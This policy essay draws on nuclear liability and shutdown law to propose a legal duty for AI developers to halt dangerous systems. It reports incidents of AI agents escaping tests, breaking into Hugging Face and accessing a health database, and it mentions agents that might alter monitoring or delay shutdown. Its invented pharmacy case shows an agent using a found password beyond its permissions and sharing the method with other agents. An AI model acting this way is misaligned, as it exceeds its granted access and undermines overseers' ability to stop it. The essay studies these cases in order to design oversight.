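The dispute with Mitsubishi concerned the owners' own losses, since the leak had not harmed anyone outside the plant. If it had, a separate set of rules would have determined who compensated the victims. Those rules govern liability, which is a duty to pay for damage, whereas responsibility for safety is a duty to prevent accidents. A company can insure itself against liability but still has to run its plant safely.

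Suppose a faulty valve causes a release of radioactivity that ruins a farmer's crop. Under ordinary law, the farmer might have to sue the operator, the valve's maker and the plant's designer, and prove which of them was at fault. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to states worldwide, make the operator alone liable to the farmer, who has to prove only that the accident caused the loss.

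Nuclear liability law makes the operator alone liable to people harmed by an accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. If a faulty valve causes an accident that harms a farmer, the operator must compensate the farmer, and the valve's maker owes the farmer nothing. The operator must have insurance or other financial security to cover such claims. It can recover money from the maker only if their contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who intended to cause the damage.

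The United States belongs to neither convention. Under its Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a court can still hold the valve's maker liable, but the operator's insurance covers the maker too. The farmer may have to prove fault under state law, although defendants lose most of their defences if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

Each large American plant carries 500 million dollars of insurance. If an accident costs more, the licensee of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about 166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With 95 reactors, the total is

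500 million + 95 × 166 million ≈ 16.3 billion dollars.

| Rules | Who pays the victims | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as revised in 2004 | The operator | At least 700 million euros; a supplementary convention adds public money, for a total of 1.5 billion |
| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | The operator | At least about 400 million dollars, of which the state may provide up to half |
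| Price-Anderson Act | The operator's insurer, then all large reactors' licensees | About 16.3 billion dollars; Congress decides what happens beyond that |
| Japanese law | The operator | No limit, but only 120 billion yen (about 800 million dollars) of required cover per site |

These limits are low for a severe accident. Japan's government has estimated compensation for Fukushima at about 9.2 trillion yen, more than 75 times the required cover. TEPCO's liability had no legal limit, but the company could not have paid that much alone, so the state financed it. Making an operator liable for everything still leaves the public exposed if the operator can't pay.

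### Whether channelling makes suppliers careless

Channelling gives victims one obvious party to claim from, and that party must be insured. It also lets insurers provide more cover. If 50 suppliers each bought a policy against the same accident, insurers could face 50 claims for it and would have to offer each supplier less cover. Suppliers like the arrangement because a company that sells a cheap valve does not want to risk bankruptcy over a reactor accident.

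India's 2010 nuclear liability law instead allowed an operator to recover compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. American and French companies negotiated to build reactors there but did not start any while the law was in force, and India repealed the provision in December 2025. Disputes over price and land also delayed those projects, so it is unclear how much the liability rule contributed.

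The main objection to channelling is that a supplier may take less care if it will never have to pay victims. Suppose a check that costs the supplier 1 million dollars would lower the chance of a billion-dollar accident by 1 in 500. The check would save society 2 million dollars on average, so the supplier ought to carry it out, but a supplier protected by channelling would save nothing by doing so.

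An operator liable for the full billion dollars would pay for the check if it could tell whether the supplier had done it properly. But if the law limits the operator's liability to 300 million dollars, the check saves it only 600,000 dollars on average, which is less than the check costs. Channelling therefore works well only if the operator is an intelligent customer and the limit is high. At San Onofre, SCE had a strong financial incentive to get a sound design but still did not find the error.

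Channelling can also seem unjust. After Fukushima, thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law makes only the operator liable. The court therefore didn't need to examine whether the suppliers were partly to blame, and a public inquiry may be the only way to do so under such a law.

### What a developer and its host can see

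A developer that runs its own model on rented computers can check its host by reading the host's audit reports, attacking its own systems to test them, and keeping the keys to its encrypted data. Some processors can also produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, which lets the developer confirm remotely that a machine is running the intended software.

Even with these checks, the developer cannot easily tell who has entered the building, whether an employee has copied a disk, or whether the host has erased an old backup. SCE was in much the same position, since it could read Mitsubishi's reports but did not work inside Mitsubishi's design office.

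A cloud host knows who its customer is, how many processors the customer uses, and how much data leaves the machines and where it goes. It can often distinguish a large training run from everyday use. It usually cannot tell what a model is doing, because encryption and the hosting contract prevent it from reading customers' data. A host that sells access to the model itself may see more, including some requests and replies.

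Suppose the law required a cloud host to halt every suspicious job. The host runs 100,000 jobs a day, and one of them is dangerous. Its monitoring catches 90 per cent of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The host would halt about 1,000 harmless jobs a day, or roughly 1,100 for each dangerous job it stopped, and some of the harmless ones might be running hospitals or payrolls.

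The host may also have a commercial interest in the decision. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers that rent computers from them, so they could be slow to cut off a valuable customer. Google also competes with some of its customers, who might reasonably fear that it would use a safety rule against them.

### The host as a backup

These limits suggest that a host's power to cut service should be a secondary safeguard, with some firm duties attached. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for giving hosts legal duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They wrote that cloud companies could secure their customers' models, keep records, check what customers reported about their computing and help enforce the rules.

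A cloud host should have to cut service promptly when the developer asks or the regulator orders it. It should have to practise this beforehand and use a method that preserves the records of what the model did. It should also have to report failures in its own equipment, as a nuclear supplier must when it finds a defect. If the barrier between its customers' machines and the internet breaks, the host is the most likely to know.

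Without a request or an order, the host should warn the developer first. If harm was evident, such as an attack on another company from the host's machines, and the developer did not respond promptly, the host might cut service itself. The law would need to protect a host that acted reasonably but turned out to be wrong. Otherwise its lawyers would probably advise it to wait.

None of these duties would excuse the operator for failing to act first.

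A cloud host is a better backup for halting than its nearest nuclear equivalent, the electricity grid operator. The host can stop an AI model's computation by disconnecting it, whereas disconnecting a reactor from the grid removes one source of power for its cooling pumps, which is why the licensee must have its own generators. But some of the companies with the most computing power own their data centres and have no separate host, so a regulator would need another way to stop them.

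### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Domestic safety regulation is only one of their four subjects, and the others mostly concern early history, strategy and international agreements. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

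Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), one of the 43 works, comes close to proposing a Paris Convention for AI. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, and only the developer would have to pay them. A theft by an AI agent from one bank's customers would not qualify, but a fault that emptied accounts at thousands of banks might.

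Trout would also require developers to buy insurance. One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no more financial incentive to prevent a disaster costing ten times its value than one that would just bankrupt it. Another is that if several companies estimate the same danger, the one that underestimates it most is likely to go ahead first. An insurer might correct that optimism by charging more, inspecting the developer or refusing cover. Nuclear insurers already inspect plants and advise on preventing losses.

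Pricing the insurance would be difficult. A 16 billion dollar loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an average annual cost of 16 million dollars. If experts' estimates of that chance ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the average annual cost would range from 1.6 million to 160 million dollars. Insurers also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggested that the state should cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers fees based on surveys of experts.

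A greater difficulty is that Trout's rule puts all liability on the developer, whereas nuclear law puts it on the operator. The two are often the same company, but in AISI's July tests Anthropic was the developer and AISI the operator. If AISI's agents had caused a catastrophe, the rule would have made Anthropic pay for the harm, even though AISI had designed the tests and run them without the usual safeguards. The rule would also shield a bank from liability if it gave an agent far too much freedom. A better version might make only the operator liable to victims, but let it recover from the developer if the model was defective. Victims would still have one party to claim from, and the developer would still have a reason to take care.

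In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also borrow from nuclear law but put more weight on documentation. They want developers to record how they weighed risks, and they suggest that a federal body could certify the results. In their view, the Price-Anderson Act shows how a limit on liability can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily.

Kierans and colleagues make the American system sound more voluntary than it is. A reactor operator needs a licence and must meet the NRC's standards whether or not it wants the liability limit. They also describe the limit as the most insurance the industry can buy, but nearly all of today's $16.3 billion would come from licensees after an accident. An AI law could still offer a liability limit as a reward for certification, but it would have to remove the limit from any developer that gave the certifier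 false information. Otherwise, a company like FirstEnergy could mislead the certifier and keep its protection.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on the rule that nuclear operators can be liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems even when other people misuse those systems. This is fairly persuasive for stolen weights, which the developer had a duty to guard. It is harder to apply to a customer who lies about how they will use a model, because the developer may have had no reasonable way of knowing.

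The strongest argument relies on ordinary negligence law, so it needs no new statute. In a 1932 American case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer might likewise be negligent for running agents without live monitoring, even if every rival did the same.

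European law is moving away from making a single party pay for harm. New rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless, and may also be able to claim from the makers of its components. This gives suppliers more reason to take care than channelling does, but each may need its own insurance. It is probably better for ordinary injuries, while channelling makes more sense for disasters so large that the available insurance might run out.

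### California's case against OpenAI

The United States has no special liability law for advanced AI, so California is using general laws. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

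The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Attorney General Bonta says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

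According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, state investigators with a subpoena got less information than a nuclear regulator can expect from a licensee.

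OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. Its openness since July counts in its favour. But the tugboat's owner could also have pointed to other companies with the same problem, and the court in that case did not accept common practice as an excuse.

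California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so how the court counts violations could matter more than the limit on each penalty. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers the same way, the maximum would be $5 billion.

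The suit would not work like nuclear compensation even if California won everything it asked for. Civil penalties go to public bodies, so Hugging Face would normally need its own claim to recover what it spent on repairs. No cloud host is named as a defendant, though the complaint allows for up to 100 defendants whom the state has not yet identified.

A separate complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names several developers as defendants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs are four organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen. They allege that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. They want a court order rather than damages.

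Bonta described his suit again in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A trial could take years, but the state may be able to obtain OpenAI's internal records well before then. Those records could show what its staff knew in June and July, and whether anyone argued for stopping the agents sooner.

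## What a halt duty on AI developers would contain

A halt duty is a legal obligation to stop training, running or offering an AI system when stated conditions are met. Developers would know in advance when they have to act, whereas in its suit California asks a court to judge, long after the event, whether OpenAI handled its agents properly. Nuclear law already contains most of the elements of such a duty.

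### Who has proposed nuclear rules for AI

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Both proposals address who should supervise developers but leave open who has to stop a dangerous system.

Researchers have made more specific proposals. Hatz's review includes a fairly new group of works on how nuclear power and other hazardous industries manage safety. Judge and colleagues (2025) want a single outside body with technical expertise to oversee AI from development to deployment. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below thresholds set in advance, as modern nuclear regulation does. Ortega (2025) wants developers to decide beforehand which events they must report.

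According to Hatz, Cha (2024), who studied the IAEA's safety regulations, is more cautious. Cha sees a use for an international body that sets standards and promotes safe use, but thinks software would be harder to monitor than nuclear material because it spreads easily and changes quickly. Private companies also dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, likewise asks governments to consider the limits of the IAEA model.

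*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI regulation start with broad principles under close supervision and add detail as knowledge improves. It contrasts this with American nuclear regulation, which began with detailed rules. Those rules failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still struck many people as too burdensome, so from the 1990s the NRC moved towards broader principles. One reason for reversing the order is that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the American military had developed the technology first, whereas most AI expertise is inside the companies.

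None of these proposals applies the principle of prime responsibility to halting. Hatz's review does not mention the principle in Cha's work or anyone else's, though a short review could easily omit it. Schuett and colleagues discuss requiring developers to have a policy that commits them to pause if they cannot put planned safeguards in place, but they draw on nuclear power's history of rules and principles, not its way of choosing who must act. Kierans and colleagues come closest, because they want AI developers to bear responsibility beyond compliance, as nuclear operators do, but they apply the idea to liability and record-keeping. Other writers may have applied the principle to halting, since the literature is growing quickly.

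### The rule, clause by clause

Put together, the nuclear requirements would give AI a rule with seven clauses:

1. Every covered system has one registered operator from the start of training. If several organizations could be the operator and none has registered, each of them counts as the operator.
2. The operator may hire contractors and let its staff make decisions, but it cannot pass on its responsibility for halting the system.
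3. An operator that knew of a serious danger, or should have known, cannot defend carrying on by showing that it had followed the regulator's rules or passed its tests.
4. The operator writes down the conditions that require a halt and the time allowed for each. The regulator approves them before the system runs.
5. Someone on duty can order a halt at any hour without asking permission. The operator may not punish anyone for halting a system in good faith, even if the halt proves unnecessary.
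6. The operator tells the regulator within an hour of finding that a system has met a stopping condition. After a serious breach, it needs the regulator's consent to restart.
7. The regulator can order an immediate halt and hold any hearing afterwards. The operator and the host must both obey.

The rule's cost would depend largely on how lawmakers define "covered". They have mostly used the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to the risk. They would use such a threshold as a first filter, followed by a proper assessment.

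A threshold for models also doesn't settle how to regulate the agents that customers build on them. If every bank with a customer-service agent had to register as an operator and submit its stopping conditions, the regulator would receive more submissions than it could review. It might be enough to register the developer for the model, and to register a deployer only when its agent can do things that are hard to reverse, such as moving large sums or changing prescriptions. A bank whose agent only answers questions about opening hours could then operate without an approved timetable.

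Without the words "should have known" in clause 3, an operator could protect itself by not looking for problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. An AI developer that switched off a monitor because it produced too many alerts should be treated no more leniently than one that read the alerts and ignored them.

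Schuett and colleagues think the leading developers can bear the kind of legal uncertainty that clause 3 creates, because there are few of them and they have millions of customers and billions of dollars. A small company would find that uncertainty harder to bear, which is another reason to keep the list of covered systems short.

Under clause 4, the operator drafts the stopping conditions because it knows its system best. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed ones themselves. But an operator might draft conditions that it never expects to trigger, so the law should set a minimum. It could require that any agent that crosses a boundary be suspended automatically, and that the operator then have an hour to either confirm that its other agents are within their limits or stop them. One hour is a guess, but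 it gives a person on duty time to check the records.

The consent requirement in clause 6 should apply only to serious breaches. If an operator needed permission to restart after every small fault, its staff would have a reason not to record them.

### California's "full shutdown"

California came close to enacting part of this rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they began training. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some models fine-tuned from them.

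The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included copies and many modified versions. The definition therefore excluded copies of published weights on other people's computers, and it might also have excluded a copy that a cloud partner ran under its own contracts.

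SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, but it let each developer set the conditions for doing so. The developer would have had to describe those conditions in detail, publish the document with any necessary redactions, and follow it as written. A developer that ignored a clear condition would probably have broken the law, but it could have kept much more discretion by writing a vague one, because no regulator had to approve the document first.

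The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The ban on use did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not cover the agents in July. The requirement for a shutdown capability would not have helped much either, because OpenAI already had one but lacked a clear rule for using it.

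Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his reasons. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the law has no kill-switch requirement. In July 2025 the Assembly committee had proposed a milder requirement,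 that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without obliging them to keep that ability.

| | Proposed halt duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer be able to stop the model? | Yes | Yes, before training | No |
| Who sets the stopping conditions? | The operator, with the regulator's approval | The developer | Nobody has to; developers publish how they manage risks |
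| How soon must it report? | One hour | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
| Whom does it protect? | Staff who halt a system | Staff who report problems | Staff who report problems |
| What can the state do? | Order an immediate halt | Sue | Seek civil penalties |

SB 53 covers risks from using models internally, which a law about releases would miss. Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as ZwillGen explains, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. These requirements would help an investigator after an incident and might make developers consider the risks more carefully beforehand.

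SB 53's reporting deadlines are too long to help with a halt. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If OpenAI had discovered its agents' escape on 8 July and the 15-day limit had applied, a report on 23 July would have been on time, ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state that copied it would learn more about dangerous systems but would still lack a rule about who must stop them.

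### An invented case: the pharmacy agents

In this invented case, a developer sells agents that order medicines for 400 pharmacies. The developer runs the agents itself on rented computers, so it is the operator and the cloud company is the host. The agents may buy only from approved wholesalers, using passwords the developer gives them.

At 02:00 on a Saturday, one agent cannot find a scarce antibiotic. It discovers a wholesaler's staff password in an old file and uses it to reserve stock meant for hospitals. It then describes the method in a shared file that the other agents read.

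| Time | Without the halt duty | With the halt duty |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | An alert tells the developer's on-call engineer that an agent has used an unknown password. She has no authority to stop the service, so she emails her manager. | Software suspends the agent. The engineer sees the same alert and has an hour to confirm that the other agents are inside their limits. |
| 02:50 | Other agents copy the method. | She cannot confirm it, so she blocks every agent from placing orders. The pharmacies' night staff switch to ordering by phone. |
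| 03:10 | The regulator knows nothing. | The developer notifies the regulator. |
| 04:00 | The host notices unusual traffic and sends the developer an automatic warning. It cannot see what the agents are doing. | The host checks its usage records at the developer's request. It finds an idle copy of the service that the developer had forgotten, and switches it off. |
| 09:00 | The manager reads the email and asks for an investigation. | Engineers find the shared file and begin cancelling the false reservations. The regulator asks for the records. |
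| 13:00 | A wholesaler complains to the host, which forwards the complaint. | The regulator warns two other developers whose agents use the same wholesaler. |
| 18:00 | Executives decide to keep the service running until they understand the fault, because the pharmacies depend on it. | The developer asks to restart with tighter limits on passwords. |
| Sunday 10:00 | A newspaper reports that hospitals are short of antibiotics. The regulator telephones the developer, which stops the agents. | The regulator agrees to the restart. |

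If the agents made four false reservations an hour, they would make 128 in the 32 hours without the rule and about three in the 50 minutes with it. The developer has the same engineer and the same alert in both cases, but the rule gives the engineer a deadline and the authority to act.

A careful developer might have stopped the agents at 02:50 without any law, much as AISI ended its runs within an hour of its alert. The rule could also fail if the engineer persuaded herself that the other agents were fine, or if the monitoring missed the password. Requiring developers to stop early means accepting some false alarms. If a pharmacist had given the agent the password by mistake, 400 pharmacies would have lost their ordering service over a minor error.

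Suppose the manager phones at 03:00 and tells the engineer to turn ordering back on. She would probably obey if there were no rule, but under the rule the developer would be in breach if it restored the service without checking the agents, and the regulator would hear about the incident ten minutes later. If the developer still refused to stop, the regulator could order the host to disconnect the machines.

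### Profit, rivals and measurement

The rule puts the duty to halt on a company that profits from continuing. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, because market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety and an accident could cost other people more than the developer could repay. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* recommends mapping who benefits from a hazard, who decides and who is exposed to the risk. In the pharmacy case, the developer benefits and decides, while hospital patients bear much of the risk.

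An outside body with the same duty would still depend on the developer for information, so the rule makes it harder for the developer to continue in secret. Software suspends the first agent even if the executives object, and the regulator learns of the suspension within an hour.

Fines do little to deter a company close to bankruptcy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on following the rules. This might still work, because even a failing developer needs chips to train its next model. None of this would stop a company determined to lie, as some of FirstEnergy's employees did over Davis-Besse, so the regulator would also need its own inspectors.

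Fear of being overtaken by rivals is a poor reason to leave an out-of-control system running, though developers often raise it as an objection to stopping. A national law would bind every developer in the country equally, and most halts under the rule would be short. A three-day halt would use up about 2.5 per cent of a four-month lead, which is the low end of AISI's estimate of how far closed models are ahead of Chinese open-weight models in hacking.

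Three days would matter more to two companies that were only a week or two apart. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. A halt duty could do the same if developers took more chances because they trusted themselves to stop in time. The regulator should therefore not accept a good shutdown procedure as a reason for weaker containment.

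A harder problem is that there is no agreed measurement for triggering the duty. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that testing models for dangerous abilities relied more on judgment than on established scientific methods, and that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards each ability required. They concluded that the law should not yet prescribe detailed thresholds. In October 2026, METR expressed doubts about Anthropic's methods, which suggests that the problem remains.

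The pharmacy rule did not need such a measurement, because the agent used a password that nobody had given it, and software can check for that. Conditions about passwords, network access and working monitors would cover much of what went wrong in July. They would not catch a model that did harm without crossing any boundary, for example by explaining to a customer how to make a dangerous virus. For that, the regulator would have to rely on tests of what models can do, so the stopping conditions would be only as good as those tests.

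### Customers, and developers out of reach

A sudden halt can hurt the people who use a system. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider, where appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible, but a developer could use it as an excuse to wait, as the executives did at 18:00 in the invented case.

An operator that has prepared a partial halt can act on much weaker evidence than one that can only halt completely. Suppose that switching off the pharmacy service would cost its customers 400,000 dollars, while blocking only its orders would cost 60,000. If the alert is real, either step would prevent 2 million dollars of harm. Switching off the service is worthwhile only if the chance that the alert is real is above 20 per cent, because 400,000 is a fifth of 2 million. Blocking the orders is worthwhile above 3 per cent.

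Customers can prepare for a halt as well. Electricity grids keep enough spare capacity to cope with the sudden loss of a large power station, so a reactor can usually shut down suddenly without causing a blackout. A hospital that depends on an AI system could likewise keep a manual procedure and practise it. The law should probably require such a backup where losing the system would endanger lives. Without backups, each new customer that cannot manage without the system gives its operator another reason not to stop it.

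A halt duty is harder to apply to foreign developers. A country can require anyone who sells a model there to name a local operator, and the EU already requires many non-EU developers to appoint a representative. A local cloud company that sells access to a foreign model could be the operator of the copy it runs. But the rule would not cover a developer that sells nothing in the country and keeps its computers elsewhere.

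Belfield thinks chips offer a way to reach such developers. The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, and many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies. The nuclear goods under international export controls, by comparison, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes barring countries without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing these chips. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be less convincing if developers found ways to need less.

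An international agreement on chips would also need wide political support. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries that make few chips might see a chip agreement the same way.

The halt duty is weakest for open-weight models, because it can bind the developer only before the weights are published. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, and that such a release could also undermine controls on chips.

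A domestic halt duty would still be worth having despite these gaps, though they limit what can be expected of it. Before Chernobyl, Western governments required their own operators to shut down unsafe plants even though they could not regulate Soviet reactors. A halt duty would protect people from the systems of domestic developers, and in the United States those developers currently include most of the leading ones.

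### Joint duties, a regulator that goes first, and prior approval

One alternative is to give the developer and the host the same duty to halt. The best argument for this is that a developer can lose control of its own tools. In July, OpenAI's agents were inside some of OpenAI's systems, and agents that could alter the monitoring or delay a shutdown command could prevent an operator from halting. The host controls the machines from outside. An equal duty would also stop a host from ignoring a dangerous customer because the customer pays well. Belfield would allow sanctions on both the developers and the data centres responsible for training runs that break the rules, depending on how much each was to blame.

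An equal duty would again leave each party waiting for the other, and hosts cannot see enough to judge most alerts. The argument about lost control is still a good one. The law could address it by turning the host's backup power to cut service into a duty once the developer has failed to respond to evidence of serious harm for a fixed period, say 30 minutes, so that the host knows when it must act.

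Another option is to require the developer to send every serious alert to the regulator, which would decide whether to halt. A public official has no revenue to lose and can compare alerts from several companies. Schuett and colleagues add that democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop technology with such large effects on society. Waiting for a regulator's decision would not always make a halt too late. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after OpenAI's first alert, so a regulator that had seen the same evidence could have taken a whole day to decide and still prevented it.

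But the regulator would have had to interpret the evidence better than OpenAI's staff did, and Schuett and colleagues think regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, which would help. Even then, a developer waiting for an official's decision would have an excuse to leave a dangerous system running. Having the regulator decide first would suit less urgent questions, such as whether to begin a very large training run. If an agent is misusing passwords, the operator should stop it and then call the regulator.

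Requiring approval before release would be meant to avoid the emergency. Belfield proposes that developers submit a structured case that a large training run is acceptably safe, as operators do for nuclear power plants. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and then decide separately whether the developer could release the finished model. As under the MONITOR Act, uncertainty would count against release. Customers such as hospitals would not yet depend on the model, so refusing approval would not disrupt their work. For open weights, approval before publication may be the only version of the rule that works.

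When a developer keeps a model under its control, approval works better alongside a halt duty than in place of one. Testers cannot foresee everything a model will do with new tools or after fine-tuning, and a developer might treat approval as proof that it need not worry. For much the same reason, nuclear regulators require a licence before a plant starts and impose a duty to stop afterwards. Davis-Besse had held its operating licence for almost 25 years when FirstEnergy found the cavity in the reactor's lid.
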